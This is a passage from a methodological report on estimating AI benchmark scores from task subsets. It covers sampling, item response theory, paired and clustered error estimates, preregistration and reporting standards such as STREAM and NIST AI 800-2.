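The correction applies only to the score on these 500 tasks, not to performance on a larger pool. Benchmark size otherwise has little effect on the standard error, which is still 4.6 points for 100 tasks from a benchmark of 14,000.

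In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out that language models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, probably because they share designs and training data. A random subset with too many easy tasks therefore raises nearly every model's score, and testing more models on that subset won't average the error away.

When models are tested on the same tasks, much of the sampling error cancels in comparisons between them. If two models' scores have the same standard error and their results have a correlation of ρ across tasks, the standard error of the difference between the scores is √(2 × (1 − ρ)) times that of one score. With ρ at 0.5 and 100 tasks drawn from 500, that is 4.1 points, compared with 5.8 if the tester drew separate tasks for each model. It is therefore better to give every model the same tasks.

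Ling and colleagues also propose a way to avoid the least representative random subsets, called BestRand. The tester draws a random pool four times the size of the planned subset and runs five existing models on it. A computer then draws 128 candidate subsets from the pool and keeps the one on which the five models' scores are closest to their averages on the whole pool. The model under test isn't used to choose the subset, so this isn't cherry-picking. Across six subset sizes, from 2% to 50% of the tasks, BestRand reduced the average error from 3.5 to 2.9 points on 44 text benchmarks and from 6.1 to 5.4 on 10 agent benchmarks.

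### Stratified sampling

Stratified sampling is an older way to prevent a lopsided draw. The tester sorts the tasks into groups before the run, for example by difficulty, and draws a fixed number at random from each group. The estimate weights each group's score by the group's share of the benchmark:

estimate = sum over groups of (N_h / N) × x_h

where N_h is the number of tasks in group h and x_h is the model's score on the tasks drawn from it.

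Suppose a model would solve 167 of the 196 easy tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 168 of the 259 medium ones and 15 of the 45 hard ones, for a total of 350 out of 500, or 70%. A tester who samples equal numbers of tasks from the three difficulty bands and averages the results without weighting can expect a score of about 61%, because hard tasks make up a third of the sample but only 9% of the benchmark. Weighting each band's score by its share of the benchmark brings the expected score back to 70%.

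If the tester instead draws 39 easy, 52 medium and 9 hard tasks, in proportion to the benchmark, the standard error is 3.9 points, hardly better than the 4.1 for plain random sampling. The bands don't help much because most of the variation in results is within them. This model fails about a third of the medium tasks, and the developers' time estimates don't help predict which ones. Grouping tasks by how earlier models did on them would predict success better.

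### Item response theory

Psychologists developed item response theory to compare people who have answered different exam questions. It gives each task a difficulty b and a slope a, and each model an ability θ, and relates them by the same curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses for whole benchmarks:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

To estimate a full score, a tester first needs the results of earlier models on every task. The tester uses a computer to find the difficulty and slope for each task, and the ability for each model, that best fit those results. The tester then runs the new model on a subset of the tasks and, keeping the tasks' values fixed, finds the ability that makes its passes and failures most likely. That ability gives a chance of success on each task the model didn't attempt. The estimated full score is the sum of these chances and the number of actual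 successes, divided by the total number of tasks.

Suppose a benchmark has 300 tasks of difficulty −1, 100 of difficulty 0 and 100 of difficulty 1, all with a slope of 1. The tester runs the 100 tasks of difficulty 0 and the model solves 50, so its ability is 0. By the formula, it should solve 73% of the easier tasks, or 219, and 27% of the harder ones, or 27. The estimated full score is 296 out of 500, or 59%, although the model scored 50% on the tasks it tried.

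Of those 296 successes, 246 are predictions. If the new model makes unusually many careless errors and would solve only 60% of the easier tasks, its true score is 51%, and the subset results would not show that the estimate is wrong.

The method also assumes that a model's results on different tasks are related only through its ability. *Enough is enough*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that real results violate this assumption, so each extra task adds less information than the theory predicts. For example, two tasks that need the same obscure fact provide little more information than one. Error bars taken directly from the formula therefore tend to be too narrow.

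### tinyBenchmarks and what came after

In 2024, testing one model on HELM, a large collection of language tests, could cost over $10,000. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce each test in such collections to about 100 questions. They combined item response theory with the idea that one question can represent many.

To find such questions, they grouped together questions that the same earlier models tended to answer correctly. The tester runs only the question nearest the centre of each group and weights the result by the group's size, so a question that represents 3% of the test counts for 3% of the score. Grouping questions this way works badly for specialised models, such as those trained for medicine or programming, because they get unusual combinations of questions right. Grouping by the questions' fitted difficulty and the abilities they require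 worked better. The final estimate combines the weighted score with an estimate from item response theory, and the weighted score counts for more as the number of questions grows.

Maia Polo and colleagues used 100 chosen questions to estimate models' full scores on MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Their estimates were off by about 2 points on average. For a model with a true score of 70%, a random sample of 100 questions would be off by about 3.6 points on average. They chose the questions using the results of three quarters of the 395 models they had data for. They warned that the method could fail for models that miss simple questions while answering complicated ones, or after a rapid rise in ability, and advised updating the questions regularly.

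In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested that warning with 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. In one experiment, they split the models at random into earlier and new ones. In another, they used the weakest half as the earlier models and the top 30% as the new ones. The table gives the average error in points.

| Method | Similar models, 50 tasks | Similar models, 200 tasks | Stronger models, 50 tasks | Stronger models, 200 tasks |
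|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| tinyBenchmarks' combined estimate | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random sample, regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Random sample, corrected average | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regression in the third row uses the earlier models to learn a formula that turns results on the sampled tasks into a full score. With 50 tasks, it beat tinyBenchmarks on models similar to the earlier ones, even though nobody had chosen its tasks carefully. On stronger models, its error was almost three times that of a plain average, because it had learned only from models with much lower scores. The tinyBenchmarks estimate lost its advantage over random sampling on the stronger models, but it didn't do as badly as the regression.

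The corrected average was the only method that still beat the plain one for stronger models. It predicts the new model's result on every task from the earlier models' results. If the predictions are higher on the sampled tasks than on the rest, the sample was probably too easy, and the method lowers the score accordingly:

estimate = score on the sample + (N − n) / N × (average prediction on the rest − average prediction on the sample)

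Poor predictions do little damage here, because with a random sample the two averages differ only by chance.

Zhang and colleagues also state that a plain random sample with twice as many tasks beats every other method. Their averages support this for stronger models, where 100 random tasks gave an error of 3.1 points, lower than any method achieved with 50. But the averages don't support it for similar models, where 100 random tasks gave an error of 3.3 points and regression with 50 tasks gave 2.9.

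How well tinyBenchmarks works also depends on how many earlier models the tester has results for. Ling and colleagues gave it results from only five and found it slightly worse on average than random sampling, on both text and agent benchmarks. The method was designed for hundreds of models, but five is a realistic number for a new and expensive benchmark.

In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) improved on tinyBenchmarks when they had results from at least 30 earlier models. They chose questions that predict the full score well without duplicating one another, then applied a regression that can also use combinations of questions. Their estimates were too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest. They advise against using such subsets for models far outside the range of the earlier ones. When they predicted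 scores for models stronger than any of the earlier ones, a method much like the corrected average worked best.

These findings suggest that regression suits a developer who tests hundreds of versions of one model during training, since it can save a lot of testing. For a new model that may be the strongest yet, a random sample is safer, with the correction applied if earlier results are available.

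### Keeping the tasks of middling difficulty

Bowyer and colleagues' method tends to pick questions of medium difficulty. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, made this into a simple rule for tests in which a model has to act: keep only the tasks that earlier agents solved between 30% and 70% of the time. (An agent here is a model together with its harness.)

The reason comes from item response theory. With a slope of 1, the information that one attempt gives about a model's ability is p × (1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. This is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.21 when p is 30% or 70%, and 0.05 when p is 5%. If nearly every agent fails a task, one more failure reveals little about ability. A band from 15% to 85% would keep every task with at least half the maximum information. Ndzomga chose the narrower band in advance to remove about half the tasks.

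Ndzomga studied eight benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, had the most agents, with 101 in 23 harnesses. The other seven benchmarks had 13 to 38 agents each, mostly in two harnesses. They cover programming (SWE-bench Verified Mini, USACO and SciCode), reproducing scientific results (CORE-Bench Hard), browsing the web (Online Mind2Web), general assistance (GAIA) and customer service (tau-bench Airline). The main results leave out SciCode because only 4 of its 65 tasks fell in the middle band. On each of the remaining seven benchmarks, the rule removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks. Overall, it removed 63%, leaving 373 of 1,006. If all tasks cost the same, this would save about $94 of the $163 cost of a typical SWE-bench Verified Mini run.

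The other rules kept the same number of tasks. One rule added tasks one at a time, always choosing the task that most improved predictions of the full score. Others drew tasks at random, spread them evenly over levels of difficulty, or took the easiest or the hardest. Ndzomga always chose the tasks without looking at the agents used for checking, then compared the rankings on the subset and the full benchmark. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. The averages below cover the seven benchmarks without SciCode.

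| Selection rule | Average rank correlation with the full benchmark |
|---|---|
| Pass rates of 30% to 70% | 0.94 |
| Easiest tasks | 0.92 |
| Random | 0.88 |
| Spread over levels of difficulty | 0.88 |
| Step-by-step selection | 0.86 |

Choosing the hardest tasks worked much worse, at 0.64 in Ndzomga's overall average. The easiest tasks did well mainly because most of these benchmarks have so many hard tasks that the easiest ones are also those of middle difficulty. On USACO, where the easiest and middle sets barely overlap, the middle tasks were clearly better.

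Ndzomga reports a higher average correlation for the even spread (0.875) than for random sampling (0.816). But the random average includes SciCode, where four random tasks gave a correlation of 0.36, and the even-spread average apparently doesn't. Without SciCode, random sampling does as well as the even spread or slightly better. The stronger argument against random sampling is its worst case. An unlucky draw on Online Mind2Web had a correlation of only 0.54, while the middle band averaged at least 0.90 on each of the seven benchmarks.

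Full scores were harder to recover than rankings. Ndzomga measured the accuracy of the predicted scores with R², the share of the variation between agents' scores that the predictions explain. When Ndzomga held out one agent at a time and used the best selection rule for each benchmark, R² averaged 0.90. Holding out a whole harness instead lowered R² to 0.65, but lowered the rank correlation only from 0.95 to 0.92. Averaged over all the selection rules, R² fell from 0.74 to 0.50.

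R² was lowest, at 0.54, when Ndzomga set aside a random fifth of the agents for testing, even though this test involves no new kind of agent. On most of these benchmarks, a fifth is fewer than eight agents, and R² is unstable in groups that small. Some of the apparent sharp drop in the accuracy of score prediction may therefore come from testing on so few agents.

### Right order, wrong scores

A subset can rank models correctly but still misestimate their full scores. For example, suppose models A and B take a benchmark of 500 tasks. Both solve the same 200 easy tasks and fail the same 100 hard ones. On the 200 tasks of medium difficulty, A solves 50% and B solves 65%.

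| | Middle 200 tasks | All 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 60% |
| Model B | 65% | 66% |
| Gap | 15 points | 6 points |

Running only the middle tasks ranks the models correctly but makes the gap between them two and a half times too large. Adding the same number of points to every score wouldn't fix this, because the subset score is 10 points too low for A and only 1 point too low for B. CTFTiny, the small set of hacking exercises, exaggerates the differences between models in the same way.

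For any model that follows this pattern, the full score is 40% plus 0.4 times the score on the middle tasks. The tester can therefore estimate the full score efficiently by running only middle tasks. With 100 of them drawn at random, the estimate of A's full score has a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 4.4 points for 100 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark.

This kind of distortion doesn't change rankings, because multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, keeps them in the same order. Ndzomga suggests this is probably why rankings held up better than scores. A new harness may make all agents better or worse by roughly similar amounts, which makes predictions of the full score inaccurate but mostly preserves the order.

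The middle tasks can rank models incorrectly when a model breaks the pattern. If B failed 40 of the easy tasks, its full score would be 58% and A would be ahead. A third model, C, might solve 65% of the middle tasks and half of the hard ones. Its full score would be 76%, ten points above B's original 66%, but the two would tie on the middle tasks. The middle-difficulty rule is therefore least suitable for detecting whether a new model can do what no earlier model could, which is what people most want to know about it.

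A high rank correlation is also easier to achieve across agents with a wide range of scores than among the top scorers. Ndzomga's results imply that roughly nine in ten pairs of agents were in the right order. The wrongly ordered pairs are probably mostly agents with similar scores, which tend to be common at the top of a leaderboard.

### Choosing whole benchmarks

Testers can also save money by skipping entire benchmarks and predicting the missing scores from the rest. This works if scores on different benchmarks mostly rise and fall together. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) checked this by applying principal component analysis to large tables of published scores, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. This method looks for a few weighted sums of the columns that reproduce as much of the variation between models as possible.

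| Table of scores | Models | Columns | Weighted sums needed for 90% of the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, by subject | 5,452 | 57 | 2 |
| MTEB, by task | 263 | 56 | 6 |
| Nine leaderboards combined | 118 | 114 | 8 |

Mathematicians call a table "nearly low-rank" if a few such sums can reproduce it. The evidence is strongest for MMLU, where every model has a score in every subject. The combined table is only 31% full, so Smola had to estimate many of its correlations from incomplete data. This evidence doesn't settle whether the models share one general ability.

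The remaining question is which benchmarks to run. Smola recommends a rule called facility location, after the problem of placing a few warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. Each benchmark counts as covered to the extent that it correlates with its closest match among the selected ones:

coverage = sum over all benchmarks j of the largest correlation between j and any selected benchmark

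Negative correlations count as zero. Suppose two chemistry tests have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.3 with a coding test. Selecting one chemistry test gives coverage of 1 + 0.9 + 0.3, or 2.2. Adding the other chemistry test raises this by 0.1, while adding the coding test raises it by 0.7.

The coverage that a benchmark adds never increases as the selection grows, a property known as submodularity. As a result, repeatedly adding the benchmark that raises coverage the most is certain to reach at least 63% of the highest possible coverage. This guarantee applies to coverage calculated from the estimated correlations, not to the accuracy of predictions for a new model.

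One MMLU subject chosen by facility location predicted unseen models' scores on the other subjects with an R² of 0.86, compared with 0.75 for a randomly chosen subject. With five subjects, the R² was 0.92 for facility location and 0.89 for random choice. If most benchmarks carry the same information, it hardly matters which five a tester runs. *SimBA* (2025) similarly found that a single well-chosen dataset from HELM or MMLU predicted the rest with very little error.

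The approach failed on a table of 83 models and 49 benchmarks that is only a third full. Smola tried seven selection rules, and none was significantly better than choosing at random. With five benchmarks, facility location had an R² of only 0.05. Too few models had scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations. Tables built from developers' announcements will usually have this problem, because the announcements overlap so little. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) therefore estimates how reliable each predicted score is, based partly on how much different prediction methods disagree.

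Comparisons between selection rules can be fragile too. An earlier version of Smola's paper recommended a different rule, based on mutual information, because it outperformed a rival rule when selecting only a few benchmarks. It turned out that rounding errors had decided an exact tie for the rival rule's first choice, and Smola withdrew the recommendation.

### New harnesses and new kinds of model

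Even a subset that reproduces rankings well can stop doing so when the harness changes. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compared rankings of the same models on the same tasks across different harnesses. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, the rankings scored 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 for Online Mind2Web, though the second figure is very uncertain and could be as high as 0.58.

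Yet Ndzomga's middle tasks kept a rank correlation of 0.91 on Online Mind2Web in a check that held out a whole harness. The two findings are compatible because Ndzomga compared the subset with the full benchmark within the held-out harness, while *Agent Evaluation Reliability* compared one harness with another. A subset can thus predict how models will rank on the full benchmark in a given harness, even if the ranking would differ in another.

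A fixed subset goes out of date as models improve. The leading models now solve over 96% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so they would pass nearly everything in a subset of tasks that 2024 models solved half the time. Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark after any big jump in ability, and at intervals to check that the subset still works. A task's difficulty also depends on the number of attempts allowed. A task that a model solves 30% of the time in one attempt is easy with ten, so a subset of medium difficulty for pass@1 may be much too easy for pass@10.

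Testers can check a selection rule on old results before relying on it. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how quickly agents operate a computer, leaves out each agent in turn, selects tasks using the other agents' results, and compares the left-out agent's score on the subset with its full score. This check is too lenient if the remaining models include one closely related to the left-out model. Leaving out a whole family of models is stricter, and Smola found that it usually made predictions worse. Leaving out every model released after a certain date comes closest to actual use, in which testers choose a subset from older models' results and use it to test newer models.

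The tester can also detect a model like C by adding a random 20 of the 100 tasks that no earlier model solved. C would probably solve about ten of them, which would show that the usual conversion doesn't apply. If a model solves none of the 20, it could probably solve no more than about 12 of the 100, so these tasks would make the estimate of its full score too low by at most about 2.4 points.

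## How to report full and subset results together

Readers can use a subset score only if they know which tasks it covers and how it relates to the full benchmark. A tester can show this with one short table and a file of per-task results, neither of which requires new runs.

### A filled-in example

Suppose a tester gives two models, A and B, a benchmark of 40 programming tasks. The tasks are numbered in project order, with five from each of eight software projects, and each model gets one attempt per task. Three tasks don't work on the tester's computers. Each model also loses a different task to errors at the company that hosts it. The 35 tasks that both models attempted form the common subset.

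| What to report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 40 |
| Omitted for both models | Tasks 36, 37 and 38: the original programmer's fix fails on the tester's computers |
| Omitted for one model | Task 30 for A and task 35 for B: host errors on three tries |
| Tasks solved, out of tasks run | A 23 of 36 (63.9%), B 14 of 36 (38.9%) |
| Possible full-benchmark score | A 57.5% to 67.5%, B 35.0% to 45.0% |
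| Score on the 35 common tasks, with 95% interval | A 62.9% (46% to 77%), B 40.0% (26% to 56%) |
| Common tasks that only one model solved | A 10, B 2 |
| A's lead on the common tasks | 22.9 points |
| Standard error of the lead | 9.1 points, or 16.2 if clustered by project |
| Fewest removals that would put B ahead | 9 tasks, or 2 whole projects |
| Configuration | Same prompt and harness for both, 2 million tokens per task, no internet access |
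| Decided before the first run | Tasks, configuration, rule for omissions, comparison on common tasks |
| Added after seeing the results | The check that removes whole projects |

If A's developer quoted each model's score on all the tasks that model ran, A would lead by 25.0 points, compared with 22.9 on the common subset. The lead would be larger because each model ran one task that the other did not, and A solved its extra task while B failed its own.

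The lowest possible full-benchmark score counts every missing task as a failure, and the highest counts every one as a success. A's lowest possible score is higher than B's highest, so the omissions can't have changed which model solved more of the 40 tasks. A's lead could still be due to luck or to the choice of tasks.

The tester counts an attempt that reaches the token limit as a failure, not an omission, because the limit is part of the configuration.

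The file accompanying the table has one row per task, with the project, each model's result and the reason for any omission. Readers can use it to recalculate every score in the table and make comparisons the tester didn't think of.

### Paired differences

When two models attempt the same tasks, the best way to compare them is task by task. Each task counts as +1 if only A solved it, −1 if only B did and 0 otherwise. A's lead is the average of these numbers. If A alone solved b tasks and B alone solved c of the n tasks, the standard error of the lead is

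√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

With b = 10, c = 2 and n = 35, the standard error of A's lead is 9.1 points. A reader with only the two overall scores would have to treat them as independent and would get 11.6 points. The paired calculation gives a 95% interval of 5 to 41 points for A's lead.

The paired interval excludes zero even though the two models' separate intervals overlap, with A's starting at 46% and B's ending at 56%. Readers often wrongly take such an overlap to mean that the models can't be told apart. An exact calculation also supports a difference. The models differed on 12 tasks, which split 10 to 2. If each model had been equally likely to win any of those tasks, a split at least that uneven would occur only 3.9% of the time.

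### Clustering by project or bug

These calculations treat the 35 tasks as independent, but A's advantage in the example comes almost entirely from two projects. A solved all five tasks in project 1, and B solved none of them. In project 2, A solved four of the five tasks that B didn't. In project 3, B solved one task that A didn't, and in project 4, each model solved one task that the other didn't. The two models solved the same tasks in the remaining projects. Perhaps B can't work with the software in the first two projects.

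A clustered standard error takes this into account. The tester subtracts the average difference from each task's result, adds up the remainders within each project and squares each project's total. The standard error is

√(sum of the squared project totals) / n

Here it is 16.2 points, and the interval for A's lead runs from −9 to 55 points, so there is only weak evidence that A would also lead on tasks from other projects. For hacking tasks, the tester should also group by shared bug, since most successes in Anthropic's Firefox test came from two bugs.

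The effect of clustering depends on what the tasks share. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on single scores, using the public results of 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified. Scores on 40 tasks drawn at random had a typical standard deviation of 7.1 points. With 20 tasks from each of two projects, it was 9.0 points, which made the scores about as precise as scores on 26 random tasks. With five tasks from each of eight projects, the standard deviation was slightly lower than with a random draw. The effect was much larger for school mathematics problems made by changing the details of a template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten.

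Clustered methods are unreliable when there are few groups. Qiu tried a common one, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling whole projects from the tasks run. Its 95% intervals contained the full SWE-bench Verified score 91% of the time with eight projects and 53% of the time with two. With one project they never did, because every resample was identical. The clustered figure of 16.2 points in the example is based on eight projects, so it could be too low.

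A tester can get around this by using results from earlier models. Qiu used ten other systems' results to estimate ρ, the correlation between tasks in the same project, then multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ), where m is the number of tasks per project. This brought the coverage to 94% or 95%, even with a single project. To compare two models, the tester would need the correlation between differences, which requires earlier results for pairs of models.

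### Intervals for small task sets

The usual 95% interval is unreliable on small benchmarks. For example, Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran. The simple formula for the standard error gives zero for a perfect score, as if the model were certain to solve any similar task.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this interval on simulated benchmarks, where they knew each model's true score. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual interval when there are many tasks.) With 100 tasks, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead:

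(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p × (1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the score, n the number of tasks and z is 1.96. For 35 successes out of 35, it runs from 90% to 100%. For A's 22 out of 35, it runs from 46% to 77%, while the usual formula gives 47% to 79%. The choice therefore matters most for scores near zero or 100%, which are common in hacking tests.

A Bayesian interval works about as well. It first assumes that every true score is equally likely, then updates that assumption with the results. For a score of 35 out of 35, it runs from 90.3% to 99.9%.

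Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual methods also give intervals that are too narrow for paired and clustered comparisons on small benchmarks. Only Bayesian methods that modelled the pairing or the clusters had the right coverage. The paired interval of 5 to 41 points in the example is therefore probably somewhat too narrow, even before accounting for clustering.

### Removing the most influential tasks

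A simpler check is to remove the tasks most favourable to the leading model, one at a time, and count how many removals it takes to reverse the ranking. In the example, removing eight of the tasks that only A solved produces a tie, and removing a ninth puts B ahead. Nine tasks are a quarter of the common subset, so the result doesn't depend on just a few tasks. But removing projects 1 and 2 also puts B ahead, by one task out of the remaining 25.

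This check is most useful for finding rankings that depend on one or two tasks, so that someone can inspect those tasks for faults. It doesn't replace a standard error, because any lead disappears if the tester removes enough favourable tasks.

Stanford AIMS Lab's table of results on Cybench, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, lets outsiders check whether removing exercises would change the order of the models. For each of eight models from 2024, it gives the share of steps the model completed in every exercise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averages 0.257 and o1-preview 0.223. That gap is equivalent to fully completing 1.4 exercises, so removing one exercise can't reverse their order, but removing two might.

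GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus are much closer, with averages of 0.198 and 0.196. On one web exercise, GPT-4o scored 1 and Claude 3 Opus scored 0. Without that exercise, GPT-4o's average falls to 0.177 and Claude 3 Opus's rises to 0.201. A reader with only the full averages would know the two models were close, but not that a single exercise put GPT-4o ahead.

### Deciding before the run

A tester who picks the subset after seeing the results can favour either model without reporting a false number. In the example, B's developer could truthfully announce that B beats A on project 3. With eight projects to choose from, a weaker model will often win at least one.

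The remedy is to write down the plan and publicly record its date before the first run. The plan should name the tasks, the configuration, the number of attempts and the main comparison. It also needs a rule for omitting tasks that doesn't depend on the models' results, such as "omit a task if the original fix fails on our computers, and retry host errors three times". A tester who must keep the tasks secret can publish a cryptographic hash of the plan (a short code that would change if anyone altered the file) and release the plan later.

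The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers such preregistration best practice. Its version includes drafting the report before testing begins. The tester could prepare the table above with its rows labelled and its results blank, so that it is easy to notice if a row later disappears.

As a rule of thumb, the Network also suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks to tune prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the reported score. On a benchmark of 40 tasks, this would leave 8 to 12 for the report, and a score of 50% would have a standard error of 14 to 18 points. Tuning on another benchmark is better because it keeps all 40 tasks for the report.

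Testers should still publish useful analyses that they think of after seeing the results. Anthropic removed the two most exploited bugs from its Firefox test only after seeing how much the models relied on them, and readers learned a lot from that. Testers should label such an analysis as chosen after seeing the results, explain why they chose it, and report how many alternatives they tried. They should also show the result on the original tasks next to it.

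Changes to a benchmark between runs need a record too. Epoch AI keeps a public change log for SWE-bench Verified. Each entry has a date, a version number and a statement about whether scores should change, so readers can tell which scores are comparable. The major upgrade of February 12, 2026 became version 2.0.0. The next day's entries, including a fix for miscounted tokens in Google's models, became 2.0.1 and 2.0.2, with a note that existing scores should stay the same. However, Epoch AI gives only typical reasons for leaving out 16 tasks, not a reason for each one.

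### What existing standards require

The most specific rules on subsets are in STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria, each of which a report can satisfy fully, partly or not at all. To partly satisfy the criterion on test size, a report must give the number of tasks the model attempted. If those tasks are a subset, the report must also give the size of the original test and "how the item subset was chosen" to satisfy the criterion fully.

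Even full credit doesn't require naming the omitted tasks. If the criterion applied to hacking tests, Anthropic's Cybench result would probably satisfy it, although Anthropic didn't name the five omitted exercises.

McCaslin and colleagues require at least a brief description of prompts, tools and harness. For full credit, developers must also report the limits on time or tokens and the sampling settings, such as temperature. Other criteria cover confidence intervals, the number of runs and results under alternative conditions. McCaslin and colleagues argue that routinely reporting these alternative results may help to combat cherry-picking. They also ask developers to state whether they set the threshold score for a dangerous ability before or after the test.

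NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2, has a wider scope. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it in January 2026 as voluntary practices and invited comments until the end of March. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft advises evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", document their settings and qualify their claims. It also treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Item-level results would show which tasks an evaluator omitted, so this advice could achieve more than STREAM's rule on subsets, but the word "consider" leaves the decision to the evaluator.

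The Princeton researchers want the guidance to also cover how much each task's result varies between runs. Failures are easier to plan around if they always occur on the same tasks.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (2025), by Zhu and colleagues, covers tests in which a model has to act. According to McCaslin and colleagues, the checklist requires reports to disclose a benchmark's limitations and explain how its builders dealt with them and how readers should interpret the results. A task that many testers can't run would be one such limitation.

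The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most legal weight of the four, because developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its requirements are broad. According to the Network's guidance, an appendix to the code requires evaluations to demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". Nobody can reproduce a subset score without knowing which tasks the tester ran, so reproducibility seems to require testers to share the task list, at least with whoever has to repeat the test.

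### How well developers comply

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to assess three of the most detailed model reports of spring 2025, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight were fully satisfied by at least one report, and another eight were satisfied only partly. No report satisfied the other seven, which include a detailed account of the settings used to bring out a model's abilities.

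Individual tests scored lower than this combined figure. The best-reported test in the Claude 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. All three reports appeared before STREAM, so these figures reflect common practice rather than disregard for a known rule. Reed and colleagues helped to write STREAM, and some of their judgements are subjective. However, two of the researchers usually scored each test separately, and the group invited the companies to object.

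In one of their cases, a setting hid a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, using a version that asked for one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must select every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

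*Evaluation Cards*, a much larger survey covering about 100,000 published results, found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside parties' records contained 16.6% of these settings and the developers' contained none. The survey drew on a shared database, so some of the missing settings may appear in the original reports. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases, and it is hard to find out why without the settings.

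### Cost, security and leaks

Most of the table costs almost nothing to fill in, because the tester already has the task list and the results, but further attempts and separate tuning tasks cost money. The Network leaves open which practices an evaluator with few resources should put first. The file of task-by-task results is a strong candidate, since readers can use it to do the paired, clustered and influential-task calculations themselves.

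Hacking tests raise a more serious objection, because a transcript may contain a working attack, and attackers could learn even from a table of passes which unrepaired flaws a model can exploit. The tester can replace the flaws' names with code numbers, keep the group labels needed for clustering, and publish the names after the software's developers have repaired the flaws.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving details that must stay secret to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and including a statement from that party in the report. The public then has to trust that party's judgement, so the statement should be specific. For example, the party could confirm how many tasks the developer omitted, whether the reasons were sound and whether the ranking stays the same when any one bug is removed.

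Publishing transcripts can also leak a benchmark's contents into the training of later models, since transcripts usually include the task and often the solution. Testers can keep them private while the benchmark is in use and release them when they retire it. Results that identify tasks only by code number don't carry this risk, because they contain neither questions nor answers. Reed and colleagues still recommend publishing one example question, with dangerous details removed if necessary, because a single question carries far less risk than a whole benchmark.

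## What a subset score shows about general capability

Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench exercises that Anthropic ran. Most readers want to use that score to judge whether the model could break into a real company's network. That judgment requires three inferences, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Inference | Mythos Preview on Cybench | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| From the subset to the benchmark | From 35 exercises to all 40 | Which tasks are missing and why, or a random draw |
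| From the benchmark to the skill in its name | From 40 competition exercises to hacking in general | A definition of the skill, tasks that cover it, and agreement with other tests of it |
| From the skill to useful or dangerous work | From hacking in general to attacks on real companies | Results from the work itself, judged as people in the field would judge them |

If a model solves all 35 exercises in a subset of a 40-exercise benchmark, its full score must lie between 87.5% and 100%. Inferences about its general hacking ability can't be bounded this way, because nobody can list all the tasks that make up hacking. Even a perfect report of the subset can therefore leave most of the uncertainty about that ability unresolved.

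### What 445 benchmarks set out to measure

In psychology, construct validity is how well a test measures what its makers want it to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) assessed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. A team of 29 experts answered a fixed list of questions about each benchmark.

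Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2% included a definition of the ability being tested, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. Only about 41% of the 445 therefore had a definition that most researchers would accept. Without an accepted definition of "reasoning", for example, researchers can't determine which tasks a reasoning test has left out.

Few benchmark builders sampled their tasks systematically. Only 17.1% drew at least some tasks at random from a defined range, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Some relied on data that was easy to get, 12.3% entirely and 27.0% in part, though a later passage of the paper seems to treat 27.0% as the total for both groups.

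Data chosen for convenience can have hidden peculiarities. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model handles large numbers.

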